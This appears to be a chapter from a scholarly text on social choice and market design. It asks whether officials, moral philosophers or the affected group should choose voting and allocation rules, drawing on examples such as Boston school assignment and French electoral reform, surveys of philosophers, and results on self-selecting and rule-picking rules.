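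Officials who understand such details can still get the rule wrong. *Minimalist Market Design* credits India's Supreme Court with understanding, in a 1992 judgment on affirmative action, that some reserved places add to what a group wins in open competition while others only guarantee it a minimum. India uses both kinds, which are hard to combine. In 1995 the court prescribed a flawed procedure for combining them, and the resulting lawsuits disrupted public recruitment until the court corrected the procedure in 2020.

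Officials can also choose the order to favor a particular group. The United States has a general quota of H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers and a smaller one for people with advanced degrees from American universities. After President Trump's 2017 executive order on hiring Americans, the Department of Homeland Security reversed the order in which it filled the two quotas. The quotas stayed the same size, but more visas could now go to people with those degrees. The department announced this aim, so critics could at least contest the choice.

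### Parties and electoral systems

Officials may fully understand a rule and choose it because it suits them. French deputies normally win their seats in a two-round runoff in each constituency. In 1981 the Socialists won a majority of the seats this way with less than 40% of the first-round vote. By 1985 they expected heavy losses, and that July parliament passed a law to distribute each department's seats in proportion to votes instead. Michel Rocard, the agriculture minister, had already resigned over the plan.

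Under the new law, the mainstream right won only a narrow majority in March 1986, and the far-right National Front took 35 seats with just under 10% of the vote. Jacques Chirac's new government restored the runoff within months. In 1988 the National Front won almost the same share of the vote but only one seat.

President Mitterrand had promised proportional representation in his 1981 campaign, so the Socialists could claim a mandate for it. They also had a respectable public argument, since a party's seats should arguably match its votes. Chirac's side had one too, because runoffs tend to produce stable majorities. Both sides therefore pass Sönmez's test of whether people can discuss an aim openly, although each chose the system likely to help it. The Socialists' mandate is also an awkward basis for deference because they owed their majority to the rule they were replacing.

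Political scientists have found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999), Carles Boix asked why some European countries adopted proportional representation in the early twentieth century, when wider voting rights were bringing large socialist parties into politics. He argued that governing parties kept the existing rules as long as they benefited from them. The older parties switched to proportional representation when the socialists were strong and the older parties were about equally matched, because each of them then risked being wiped out. They kept the old rules if the socialists were weak, or if one older party could gather most of the anti-socialist vote, as the Conservatives did in Britain.

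Kenneth Benoit generalised this reasoning in *Models of Electoral System Change* (2004), predicting that an electoral system changes when a group of parties has the power to change it and each expects to win more seats under the alternative. Those expectations can be wrong, so a party may vote for a system that later hurts it. Some scholars think Boix put too much weight on seats. Thomas Cusack, Torben Iversen and David Soskice argued in 2007 that proportional representation appealed to parties whose business supporters wanted to cooperate with organised labour. This explanation is also based on parties' interests, so it gives a designer no more reason to treat a governing party as a neutral client.

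This objection is much weaker for schools and armies. Deferring to officials is easier to defend when they have nothing to gain from the results of the rule they choose. Boston's School Committee members, for example, kept their posts regardless of which half of the seats the district filled first.

### What it takes to hand over a decision

A designer who wants officials to make the decision has to put it in terms they can use. Asking Boston's School Committee about the order of precedence would have been useless in 1999, but anyone could have asked its members whether a local child lucky enough to win an open seat should take up a reserved one instead. They could have answered that without any mathematics, and the programmers would have known from the answer what to do.

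Officials also need to see the likely effects before they decide. A table of how many local children would get in with no priority, with full priority and with each version of the compromise could have shown the committee that one version of "half" had almost no effect. Somebody should then compare the forecast with the results. A single year's assignments might have exposed the problem by showing how few local children were getting open seats.

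The public needs this information too, because officials can't answer to voters who misunderstand the policy. *Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez 2020) surveyed 1,013 people and found that misunderstanding of reserve systems was widespread, and that it can lead people to support policies that serve their interests badly. Publishing the percentage of reserved seats without the order in which reserved and open seats are filled could mislead the public further.

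Translation and disclosure don't curb self-interest, and may even make it more effective. A governing party could use a clear table of seats under each electoral system to choose the one that limits its losses. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wanted rules to rest on near-unanimous agreement. A more modest safeguard is delay, which makes it harder for parties to predict whom a rule will help. In 2019 France barred changes to its electoral rules in the year before an election. Such a ban would have stopped the Socialists from using their law of July 1985 in the election of March 1986, but it wouldn't have stopped Chirac from restoring the runoff about two years before the next election, when it was already easy to guess that the National Front would lose most of its seats.

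## Should designers leave the choice to philosophers?

The French politicians who changed the electoral law in 1985 and 1986 could estimate how many seats they would gain or lose. Moral philosophers rarely have that kind of stake in a voting rule or a school's priorities. They also spend years on questions that officials have to settle alongside their other work. Li leaves the overall verdict on a design to others, and he suggests that philosophers, like policymakers, could give it because they "have the benefit of specialized training and long reflection".

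### The case for moral expertise

For part of the twentieth century, most leading moral philosophers would have declined to make this choice. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad thought it was not a moral philosopher's job to tell people what they ought to do. Singer (2024) recalls challenging this view as a young lecturer at Oxford, in a three-page article called *Moral experts* (1972).

Peter Singer argues that to reach a sound moral conclusion, you have to gather information, decide which of it is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and watch for your own bias. Someone deciding whether it is right to eat meat, for instance, has to allow for their own desire to eat it. In the text reprinted in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, Singer concludes that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and have "ample time to gather information and think about it", should reach soundly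 based conclusions more often than people who don't. The claim is modest, since it allows that the experts will sometimes be wrong and everyone else will often be right.

Philosophers also train to find inconsistencies. That could have helped in Boston, where Superintendent Payzant opposed trading some priorities because they arguably belong to particular students. People can usually trade what belongs to them, although voters may not sell their votes. A philosopher would ask whether a sibling priority is more like ordinary property or a vote, and why. If the priority exists to spare parents a second school run, a family that gladly gives it up loses nothing, but if it exists to reduce traffic, the neighbours also have an interest in it.

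### What philosophers believe

A designer who wants to defer to philosophers has to decide which ones. Li quotes David Chalmers's remark that philosophical arguments typically lead "not to agreement but to sophisticated disagreement". Two large surveys have measured this disagreement. The first, in 2009, covered 931 philosophers from 99 departments and is the source of Li's figure for consequentialism. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the second, from 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed.

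Both surveys covered three families of ethical theory. Consequentialists judge actions by their results. Deontologists hold that some actions are wrong even when they would have the best results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The table gives the percentage of respondents who accept or lean towards each theory.

| Whose answers count, and how | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics |
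|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, all respondents, including those who chose several theories | 32.1 | 30.6 | 37.0 |
| 2020, all respondents, but only those who chose a single theory | 19.7 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| 2020, about 100 selected departments, single theory | 22.5 | 21.3 | 18.2 |
| 2009, 99 departments, single theory | 25.9 | 23.6 | 18.2 |

No theory comes near a majority in any row, and the order depends on how the answers are counted. Deontology falls from second place in the first row to last in the second, because many of its supporters also accept another theory. The third row uses the same counting method as the second but includes only departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey, most of them highly ranked, and the order of the theories is the reverse of the second row's. The margins are thin (deontology leads consequentialism in the third row by about eight people), so these rankings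 don't show what philosophers as a whole prefer. A designer could honestly report three different rankings from this one survey.

The answer sometimes depends heavily on which philosophers are asked. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers can't tell how much of this gap arises because studying the subject changes people's views and how much because people who already hold those views choose to study it, and a designer who consults only ethicists has the same difficulty in interpreting their views.

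A decade of reflection doesn't seem to bring philosophers closer to agreement. Among people who answered both of Bourget and Chalmers's surveys, the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, virtue ethics rose from 16.0% to 18.7%, and the share who gave some other answer or none rose from 31.8% to 36.8%. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer these figures as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

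These figures may exaggerate the disagreement that matters to a designer. Neither survey asked about voting rules, and people with different theories can reach the same practical conclusion. A consequentialist and a deontologist can both object to a dictator. Philosophers also seem to agree more about what is false than about what is true. Fewer than a fifth of those asked in 2020 thought that well-being consists in satisfying desires, a view close to what economists usually assume when they measure welfare. Li cites the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who similarly thought that if most philosophers affirm any thesis, it is a negative one.

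### Combining their verdicts

If philosophers disagree, a designer might ask a panel of them and combine their answers. But combining the answers requires an aggregation rule, so the designer would still have to choose one.

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, studies an idealised version of this problem. On one theory, moral facts consist in what a group of advisers would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that fully rational people would all want the same things, in which case there would be no differences to reconcile. Adler thinks it is also reasonable to doubt this, because two people can be consistent and impartial and still weigh equality against total welfare differently. If the advisers disagree, the theory needs a rule for combining their rankings into one.

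Adler keeps Arrow's universal domain, Pareto and independence conditions, and requires anonymity instead of merely ruling out a dictator. He adds that if every adviser thinks $x$ at least as good as $y$, then it is at least as good. He avoids Arrow's impossibility result by allowing the collective ranking to leave some pairs unranked. With three or more options, exactly one rule then remains, which he calls the Unanimity Rule:

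$$x \succsim y \iff x \succsim_k y \text{ for every adviser } k$$

$\succsim$ means "is at least as good as", and $\succsim_k$ is adviser $k$'s view. Whenever two advisers strictly disagree about a pair of options, neither option is better and the two options aren't equally good.

Suppose a city asks three philosophers to rank instant runoff, Copeland's method and plurality. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers Copeland, then instant runoff, then plurality, and the third prefers Copeland, then plurality, then instant runoff. All three put Copeland above plurality, so the panel can advise the city against plurality. But it can't say whether Copeland is better than instant runoff, because the first philosopher disagrees with the other two.

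A majority vote would choose Copeland by two to one. Adler shows that majority voting can meet his conditions if the advisers' possible disagreements are limited enough, for example if their number is odd and their rankings are always single-peaked. But the city can't know that in advance, and another panel's votes might produce a cycle, as the committee of three's did. The city could drop independence and use the Borda count, or ask the philosophers how strongly they hold their views. Adler doubts that a rule could measure and compare the strength of moral preferences. He points out that it would be odd to say that a new law on factory farms would leave a believer in animal rights "morally better off" than a sceptic.

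His result applies less directly to real philosophers. He counts the advisers equally because their preferences are supposed to determine the moral facts. A real philosopher's opinion is at most evidence about those facts, so a designer could reasonably give some philosophers more weight than others. But somebody would have to set the weights, and there is no agreed test of which philosophers are better.

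### Do philosophers judge more reliably?

Expertise might still justify deference if individual philosophers made better judgments than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested part of this claim. They describe professional philosophers as a "best case" population, because their extensive training ought to make them especially good at using principles to guide their moral judgments.

Some of their scenarios were versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the other you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Many people would turn the trolley but not push the man. The doctrine of double effect offers a justification for this difference, which is that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would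 be wrong to cause the same harm as a means.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave scenarios of this kind to philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied the order. The order shifted the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts, though it shouldn't matter to someone with a settled view of both cases. Participants were then asked whether they accepted certain general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, and the philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had read the scenarios. This is awkward for the defence of expertise, because philosophers are supposed to use principles to correct their reactions to particular cases.

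In a second study, published in 2015, the same researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. The order still affected judgments, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or who claimed expertise on the issue.

Bourget and Chalmers found the same effect in their much larger survey. Among philosophers who wouldn't push the man, 16.5% also refused to turn the trolley when the trolley question came first, and 32.9% refused when the footbridge question came first. Nearly all who would push the man would also turn the trolley, whichever question came first.

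A panel on voting rules could be open to the same influence. Its briefing might begin with Alaska, where instant runoff eliminated the Condorcet winner, or with a Condorcet winner who has hardly any first-place votes. Nobody has tested whether the order would change a panel's advice, but whoever chose the order would be rather like a chair who sets an agenda.

Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes an argument from analogy that some philosophers give in reply. They argue that untrained people's mistakes about physics don't cast doubt on a physicist's judgment, so ordinary people's biases shouldn't count against philosophers. The experiments weaken this reply because they tested philosophers directly. The analogy is also weak because a physicist whose predictions fail will usually find out, while a philosopher with a mistaken view about trolley problems may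 defend it for an entire career.

A better reply is that the trolley puzzle is unusual. Bourget and Chalmers checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of their questions and found only two order effects that passed a strict test, when chance alone would produce about one. They also tested nine other pairs of related questions, including the footbridge case and the question about ethical theories, and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. A test this strict could have missed smaller effects, but reordering the questions evidently doesn't always change philosophers' views.

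It may also be reasonable for one case to influence the next. Someone who has just refused to push the man may notice for the first time that turning the trolley kills a person too. And philosophers normally work by publishing arguments and revising them after other people criticize them. An experiment that uses a questionnaire and a short delay can't show the effect of years of such criticism.

On balance, the experiments are good evidence that a philosopher's immediate reaction to a case deserves no more trust than anyone else's. They are not a reason to trust it less, since the other groups did no better.

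### The right to decide

Even if philosophers agreed and judged reliably, they might have no right to choose a rule for everyone else. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued this in *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981). Philosophers detach themselves from the opinions of their own community to look for conclusions that are true for everyone. Democratic laws are instead based on having been made by the people who live under them. Walzer therefore thought citizens have a right to make law even when they make it badly. He was mainly concerned that judges might use philosophers' theories of rights to overrule legislatures, and he did not object to philosophers trying to persuade their fellow citizens.

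David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), breaks the case for rule by experts into three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know the answers better than others, and those people should therefore rule. He is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. He calls the inference from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

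Estlund's reason is that authority over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and any list of experts is open to reasonable objections. Even if education makes people wiser, educated people may share unidentified biases. Someone might worry about this because, of the 1,785 respondents to the 2020 survey, 1,365 were men and 1,004 worked in the United States. A family in Boston could accept that the respondents reason carefully and still doubt that they would notice everything that matters to their child.

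The usual reply is that some decisions are better than others and that majorities make mistakes. Richard Arneson, whose theory of equal opportunity Hitzig found in Boston's school match, has argued that democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. This reply is strongest when a majority might choose a rule that permanently shuts out a minority, which would then have little reason to care that the procedure was democratic. Walzer himself accepts that a majority may not take away other people's political rights. Somebody has to say what those rights include, and philosophers can help with that.

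Estlund can accept most of this. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random procedure would. He disagrees with Arneson about whether better results are enough to give it authority.

### Experts and the public in AI

The same dispute arises in artificial intelligence, where somebody has to decide which requests a system should refuse. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of setting such norms. In "epistocratic" approaches, developers consult ethical theories or defer to experts, while in "democratic" approaches the people affected decide.

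Steingrüber and Baum first consider which approach gives better results. People may know their own interests better than experts do, though they sometimes seem to vote against them. Defenders of democracy also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, independently of the others, a majority of 101 voters will pick it about 98% of the time. But if each voter has a 40% chance, the majority will pick it about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters are almost never fully independent, and that the theorem could also support using a large panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, whereas many people prefer a vote because they doubt that there are moral truths.

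Another argument for democracy is that experts would be coercing people. If nobody can prove that a norm is correct, imposing it needs some other justification, perhaps the consent of those affected. Steingrüber and Baum find this more promising than the complaint that experts would hold illegitimate authority over people, since an AI system can restrict what people do without giving them orders. But they think the argument is incomplete. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself. Experts might also justify their norms with a method for handling moral uncertainty, such as weighting each ethical theory by how likely it is to be true and choosing the option with the highest expected value. And a democratic procedure needs rules too, which some of the people affected may reject. What everyone accepts may be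 too little to guide the system.

They conclude that neither approach may be enough on its own. For at least some uses, they suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and adding safeguards against a few similar systems dominating the market. They leave open which parts of the decision should go to experts.

Their point about alternatives leads to a different conclusion for voting rules. A user can switch to another AI system, but a citizen who dislikes how her city counts votes can't choose a different method for its elections. Experts who choose an electoral rule therefore need a stronger justification than experts who choose the norms for one product among many. A club that hires a philosopher to design its elections is closer to the product case if members can easily leave.

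### Verdicts and analysis

A designer or a city council can use philosophers' analysis and still reach its own verdict. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) defends a role of this kind, in which philosophers help people make more informed choices without expecting everyone to agree on how much weight each consideration deserves. For example, a philosopher could examine whether a school priority is more like a bicycle or a vote without telling Boston to ban trades.

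The objection from disagreement is much weaker against analysis. Two philosophers who would choose different rules can still agree that an argument is self-contradictory, and a council learns more from their best objections to each other than from an average of their conclusions. Order effects also matter less, because a council can check an argument for itself and ask to hear the cases in a different order. The objection from legitimacy does not apply as long as the council is free to ignore the advice. The remaining danger is that the adviser chooses which considerations to raise, as does a designer who practises informed neutrality. Hiring advisers who disagree with one another reduces that danger and costs little.

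Relying on philosophers' verdicts is harder to defend. Someone has to choose the philosophers and the rule for combining their views, and for a public election even a unanimous panel would have to explain why its agreement binds anyone else. Unanimous verdicts do avoid the first problem. They will mostly rule options out, as in the city that learned only that Copeland was better than plurality, but that could still help a council with too many options.

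The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. Steingrüber and Baum mention an arrangement in which the public says which considerations matter, and experts can then add missing ones or veto some of those listed. When an expert adds a consideration, people have more to think about and can still decide that it doesn't matter. But an expert with a veto can remove the consideration a voter cares about most, and knowing more about ethics doesn't by itself give anyone the right to do that.

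## Can a group choose its own rule without an endless regress?

If neither officials nor philosophers have a clear right to choose a rule for everyone else, perhaps the people who will live under it should choose. But they will often disagree, and then they need another rule to settle the disagreement. Suppose a club holds a majority vote on whether to use plurality or the Borda count for its elections. A member on the losing side can ask why a majority should decide this. If the club votes on that too, she can ask the same about the new vote, and so on without end.

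In practice, a group can easily avoid the regress by starting with some rule, and most groups start with whatever rule they already have. It is harder to explain what gives that rule authority. If the right to use a rule can only come from an earlier decision under another rule, the chain either goes on forever or ends at a rule that nobody had a right to impose. The group therefore needs a reason to stop at a particular rule.

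Voting on how to vote may make agreement less likely. Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, points out that procedures are often more numerous and more complicated than the options the group started with. A group that can't agree on a procedure probably won't agree on a procedure for choosing procedures. If it does, the chosen procedure may still win so narrowly that it is almost as controversial as its rivals.

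Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) think, in *Social Mechanism Design*, that the fear of a regress is unfounded because people's views about rules have a simple structure. Hardly anyone would insist on a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, want a scoring rule such as Borda to select that rule, and want plurality to select the scoring rule. This is plausible for individuals, but it doesn't remove the disagreement between them. A supporter of Borda may well favour Borda at every level, and a supporter of majority rule may favour majority rule at every level, so the club still has no consistent place to stop even though each of them does.

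Abramowitz and Mattei also look for decisions that as many people as possible will accept. In one of their examples, two friends want to eat at one restaurant, and the third prefers another but thinks majority rule is fair. All three accept the majority's choice, two because they like the restaurant and one because of how it was chosen. Such wide acceptance isn't always possible. If 100 people vote on a change to the status quo, there are 50 possible thresholds from simple majority to unanimity. If each person accepts only one threshold and doesn't care about the result, even the most widely accepted threshold may have only two supporters.

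### Agreement before interests are known

Buchanan and Tullock described the regress in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) and turned to unanimity to avoid it. Unanimity has a special claim to settle the choice of a rule because it leaves no outvoted member to ask why the rule binds her.

Unanimous agreement is rare, and one person can hold out for a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock thought unanimity would be easier to reach on rules than on particular decisions, since people choosing a rule for many future votes don't know which side they will be on. Requiring more votes to pass a measure makes it harder for others to impose decisions that hurt any one member, but it also means more time and bargaining. Each member will want the threshold that minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining, so a group may unanimously agree to make its later decisions by less than unanimity.

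The political scientist Douglas Rae studied a simpler version of this choice in 1969, and Michael Taylor published a general proof the same year. In their model, every vote is between a proposal and the status quo. Voters decide independently, and all have the same chance of supporting the proposal. Everyone wants the rule that will most often produce the result they vote for. With an odd number of voters, that rule is simple majority.

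Take three voters with even odds. Under majority rule, you lose only when both of the others vote against you, which happens a quarter of the time, so you get your way with probability 0.75. Now suppose that a change needs all three votes. Half the time you oppose it and can block it. The other half you support it, and it passes only if both of the others do too:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.625$$

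The general proof relies on the fact that, however people vote, majority rule satisfies at least as many of them as any other rule. If everyone starts in the same position, each person's chance of getting their way equals the average share of the group that gets its way, so majority rule maximises that chance too. Choosing one of the three as dictator by lot, for example, gives each person a two-thirds chance, which is lower than under majority rule.

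The result assumes that getting a change you oppose is no worse for you than having one you support blocked. With three voters, majority rule imposes a change you oppose one time in eight and blocks one you support one time in eight. Unanimity never imposes a change you oppose, but it blocks one you support three times in eight. Unanimity is therefore better for you if an imposed change is more than twice as bad as a blocked one, as it might be if you could lose your home.

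Whether people vote independently matters even more. Suppose the other two voters always vote together. Under majority rule, they always get their way, while you get yours half the time. Requiring unanimity would give each voter a 0.75 chance of getting their way, so you would want it and they wouldn't. Members of a permanent minority are in roughly this position, and both they and the majority know it when they choose the rule.

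Actual unanimous agreement ends the regress for the people who take part in it. But Rae and Taylor show only what people would choose under certain assumptions, which is not the same as actual agreement, and someone has to pick those assumptions. If talks fail, the existing rule usually stays in place, which favors anyone who benefits from it.

The United States adopted its current Constitution by breaking a rule in its first one, the Articles of Confederation, which required all thirteen states to consent to any amendment. The delegates who drafted the replacement in 1787 declared that nine states could put it into force among themselves. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, joined only in 1790, the year after George Washington took office. Few people now think this makes the Constitution illegitimate, which suggests that a rule's authority doesn't have to come from the rule before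 it.

### Rules that choose themselves

The chain could also end at a rule that would select itself if the group used it to choose among rules. This argument is circular, but a rule that failed the test would be harder to defend, because its supporters would have to explain why people should trust it with every decision except the choice of rule.

Semih Koray, a Turkish economist, made the idea precise in 2000. In his model, people have strict rankings of the options and know what each rule would select. They care only about results, so each person ranks the rules by how much they like the option each one selects. A rule is self-selective if, for every profile and every finite list of competing rules, it picks itself when people rank the rules in this way. (Rules that select the same option tie, and it is enough for the rule to pick itself under some way of breaking the ties.)

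Familiar rules fail quickly. Suppose nine people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | x, y, z |
| 3 | y, z, x |
| 2 | z, y, x |

Plurality selects x. Borda selects y, with 12 points to 8 for x and 7 for z. If the group uses plurality to choose between these two rules, the four people who like x best vote for plurality. The other five prefer y to x, so they vote for Borda, and plurality fails to select itself.

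Borda fails with the five voters described earlier, where it elects B and plurality elects A. With only two rules to choose from, the Borda count is a majority vote. Three of the five voters prefer plurality because it elects A, so the Borda count selects plurality over itself.

The committee of three, whose majorities run in a circle, shows that no rule that decides between two options by simple majority can always select itself over a rival. Suppose the rule selects A. The committee then uses it to choose between that rule and one that lets the third member decide, which would select C. Two of the three members prefer C to A, so the rule selects its rival. If the rule selects B instead, it loses in the same way to a rule that lets the first member decide, and if it selects C, it loses to one that lets the second member decide.

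Koray proved that this problem is general. With three or more options, a rule that treats the options alike and selects any option everyone ranks first is self-selective only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship is self-selective because the dictator is happy to keep a rule that always selects their favourite. This ends the regress, but almost nobody except the dictator would accept it.

One way out is for a constitution to exclude inefficient rules first. Koray and Arkadii Slinko showed in 2008 that other self-selective rules then exist, but somebody has to adopt that constitution. The assumption that people care only about results is also strong. It reduces the choice of rule to the original choice among candidates, and it leaves out anyone who thinks Borda is the right rule even when their own candidate loses under it.

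In 2004, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied a more realistic choice, in which people pick a rule before they know how they will vote. As in Rae's model, people vote independently on a proposal against the status quo, but some are more likely than others to support change. A rule is a number $s$, and a proposal passes if at least $s$ people vote for it. The rule is self-stable if there is no other threshold that at least $s$ people strictly prefer, so a group that used the rule to vote on replacing it would keep it.

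If three voters are each equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, majority rule is self-stable. Unanimity isn't, because all three would vote to switch to majority rule, which raises each voter's chance of getting their way from 0.625 to 0.75. When members differ in how often they support proposals, there may be no self-stable rule. Suppose that in a group of five, three members each support half of all proposals, another supports a third, and the last supports a fifth. The table gives each member's chance of getting their way.

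| Votes needed | First three members | Fourth member | Fifth member | Who would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.267 | All five prefer 2 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.583 | 0.483 | Fourth and fifth prefer 3 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.725 | First three prefer 2 |
| 4 | 0.567 | 0.717 | 0.817 | First four prefer 3 |
| 5 | 0.508 | 0.675 | 0.808 | All five prefer 4 |

Whatever the threshold, the members who want a different one have enough votes to change it. Three members would lower the threshold from three votes to two, and the other two would then have enough votes to raise it again. The group could go back and forth forever.

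Barberà and Jackson propose a separate threshold for amendments. If this group requires three votes for ordinary proposals and four to change that threshold, the combination is stable, because only three members want to lower the threshold and only one wants to raise it. Barberà and Jackson proved that every group has at least one stable combination of this kind. But this group would also be stable with two votes for ordinary proposals and three for amendments, so it can't use stability to choose between the combinations, and the regress moves to the amendment threshold. A rule may also last only because it is hard to change, so its stability is little evidence that anyone had a right to impose it.

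### Choosing a decision without choosing a rule

Dietrich proposes that a group skip the choice of rule and go straight to a decision. Besides ranking the options, each person submits a procedural judgment, which is their view of which aggregation rule is the right one for the decision. This can differ from the rule that would help their favourite win. The group then picks the option that the largest number of these rules would select, counting one rule for each person. If $p$ is the profile and $f_i$ is the rule that person $i$ judges right, the support for an option $o$ is

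$$L(o) = \#\{i : f_i(p) = o\}$$

Suppose that four of the nine people in the earlier example think plurality is the right rule, three think Borda is and two think a two-round runoff is. (The four who favor plurality needn't be the four who like x best.) If the group holds a plurality vote on the rules and uses the winner, it uses plurality and gets x. But Borda selects y, and so does the runoff, where y beats x five to four in the second round. Five people therefore think y is the right result of these ballots, although they disagree about which rule is right. So $L(x) = 4$ and $L(y) = 3 + 2 = 5$, and the group chooses y.

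When more than half of the group thinks the same rule is right, this method gives the same result as that rule. It can also succeed when no two people agree on a rule. Nine people could support nine different rules that all select the same option.

Dietrich defends his method with a theorem much like May's for majority rule. He requires that the decision not depend on who submits which rule, that it depend only on what the submitted rules select, and that it treat the options alike. He also requires that if an option is already winning or tied, and one more person switches to a rule that selects it, that option wins outright. His method is the only one that meets these conditions for every possible combination of ballots and rules.

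The regress therefore ends for anyone who accepts the conditions, but the conditions are value judgments too, and the last one is open to dispute. Suppose three people prefer different rules, which would have the group build two houses, one house and none, respectively. The method produces a three-way tie, although one house looks like the obvious compromise. Dietrich excludes such cases by applying his method only where it would be improper to assume that some options are closer together than others, as in an election between candidates. He also concedes that if people could say more about the rules, such as which one they think is worst, the usual dilemmas would return and the group would have to decide how to "aggregate the aggregations".

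His method also resembles plurality in one respect. If the three rules in the example had selected three different options, the four supporters of plurality would have got their way over the other five. Someone who thinks plurality is a bad way to choose among candidates might object to his method for the same reason.

It is also easy to manipulate. If one of the three people who judge Borda right prefers x, she can submit plurality instead, and x wins by five to four. Dietrich suggests collecting procedural judgments before people know which rule will help them. He admits that many people have no considered view about the right rule, and thinks his assumptions fit whole societies less well than committees that discuss their procedures.

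### When people care which rule was used

In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) argue that this method works only for people with a particular kind of procedural judgment. Someone may want the Borda winner to win and accept any method that selects it. Someone else may want the group to use Borda itself, including when the ballots are different. On the nine people's ballots, these two wishes seem equivalent because Borda and the group both select y.

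But the group used a fourth rule, not Borda, and none of the nine had judged that rule right. If plurality and the runoff had agreed on some other option, they would have outweighed Borda by six to three. Telling Borda's supporters that the group followed their rule would mislead them about what would have happened with other ballots. Abramowitz and Mattei call this "counterfactual deception".

| How the group decides | People satisfied if they want their rule's winner to win | People satisfied if they want their rule to be used |
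|---|---|---|
| The most popular rule, plurality | 4 | 4 |
| The method that counts what each rule selects | 5 | 0 |

Dietrich saw part of this problem. He mentions that a group of democrats might reject a benevolent dictator who always did what the majority wanted, even though the results would be the same as under majority rule. His method treats such a dictator and majority rule as equivalent.

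The criticism matters most for regular elections, where a losing party has good reason to ask what would happen if it gained votes next time. It matters less when a committee makes a single decision and its members mostly want a defensible result. Even then, the members should know which method they are using before they vote.

### Picking the most consistent rule

A group could test the rules on its ballots instead of asking people about rules. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) define a rule-picking rule in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* as a function that takes a list of acceptable rules and a set of ballots, and returns the rule to use (or several, if they tie). Their method divides the voters into two groups at random, applies each rule to the two groups separately, and counts the pairs of options that the two resulting rankings order differently. It repeats this with new random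 splits and picks the rule with the least disagreement on average.

Suppose 100 people rank three options a, b, c, another 100 rank them a, c, b, and another 100 rank them b, c, a. Plurality ranks the options by first places, of which a has 200, b has 100 and c has none. Two random halves of the group will almost always agree on that order. Veto ranks the options by how few people put them last. Each option is last on exactly 100 ballots, so the fewer of those ballots are in one half, the more are in the other. The two halves will therefore almost always produce opposite rankings under veto, so the method picks plurality.

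The idea comes partly from peer review. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two panels review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers. Many researchers took this as a sign that acceptance was arbitrary. Berker and colleagues tried different ways of combining reviewers' scores for proposals to use an observatory's telescopes. Ranking proposals by their average score produced a disagreement of 0.364, and ranking them by their highest score produced 0.409, where 1 would mean opposite rankings. In simulations where the items had a true order, the method selected the rule best suited to recovering it.

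Consistency is a good test for reviewers because they are a small sample of the people who could have done the job, and nobody wants a proposal to fail because of who happened to read it. But in an election, everyone who wanted to vote has done so, and there is no second electorate whose result ought to match. Berker and colleagues also applied the method to 25 American city elections. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves on every split they tried, but it wasn't always the same rule. A city that repeated the test for each election could end up changing rules between elections.

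The method also needs value judgments from elsewhere. A rule that ranks options alphabetically is perfectly consistent, so a designer has to accept only rules that treat the options alike. A rule that always declares a tie is perfectly consistent too, so the designer has to count each tied pair as half a disagreement. Both corrections are sensible, but the designer makes them because people want more from a rule than consistency.

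Consistency can also conflict with fairness. Suppose 60% of a large town want one festival every year and 40% want another. A majority vote will give the same result in almost any random half of the town. Drawing one ballot at random each year would give the minority its festival about two years in five, but if two halves of the town each drew a ballot, they would pick the same festival only 52% of the time. Someone who chooses majority vote for its consistency has therefore also taken a position on whether the minority should ever get the festival it wants.

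Rule-picking rules even have an impossibility theorem of their own. Berker and colleagues consider three properties:

- If every ballot is turned upside down, the chosen scoring rule should be reversed too, so that plurality becomes veto.
- If everything below first place is noise, the method should choose plurality.
- If the method chooses a rule for each of two groups separately, it should choose the same rule for the groups combined.

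They prove that no method that treats voters alike has all three properties, and their own method lacks the third. They reasonably defend this choice by arguing that a rule that suits two different groups may not suit the combined group. But a designer has to decide which property to give up, as with Arrow's conditions.

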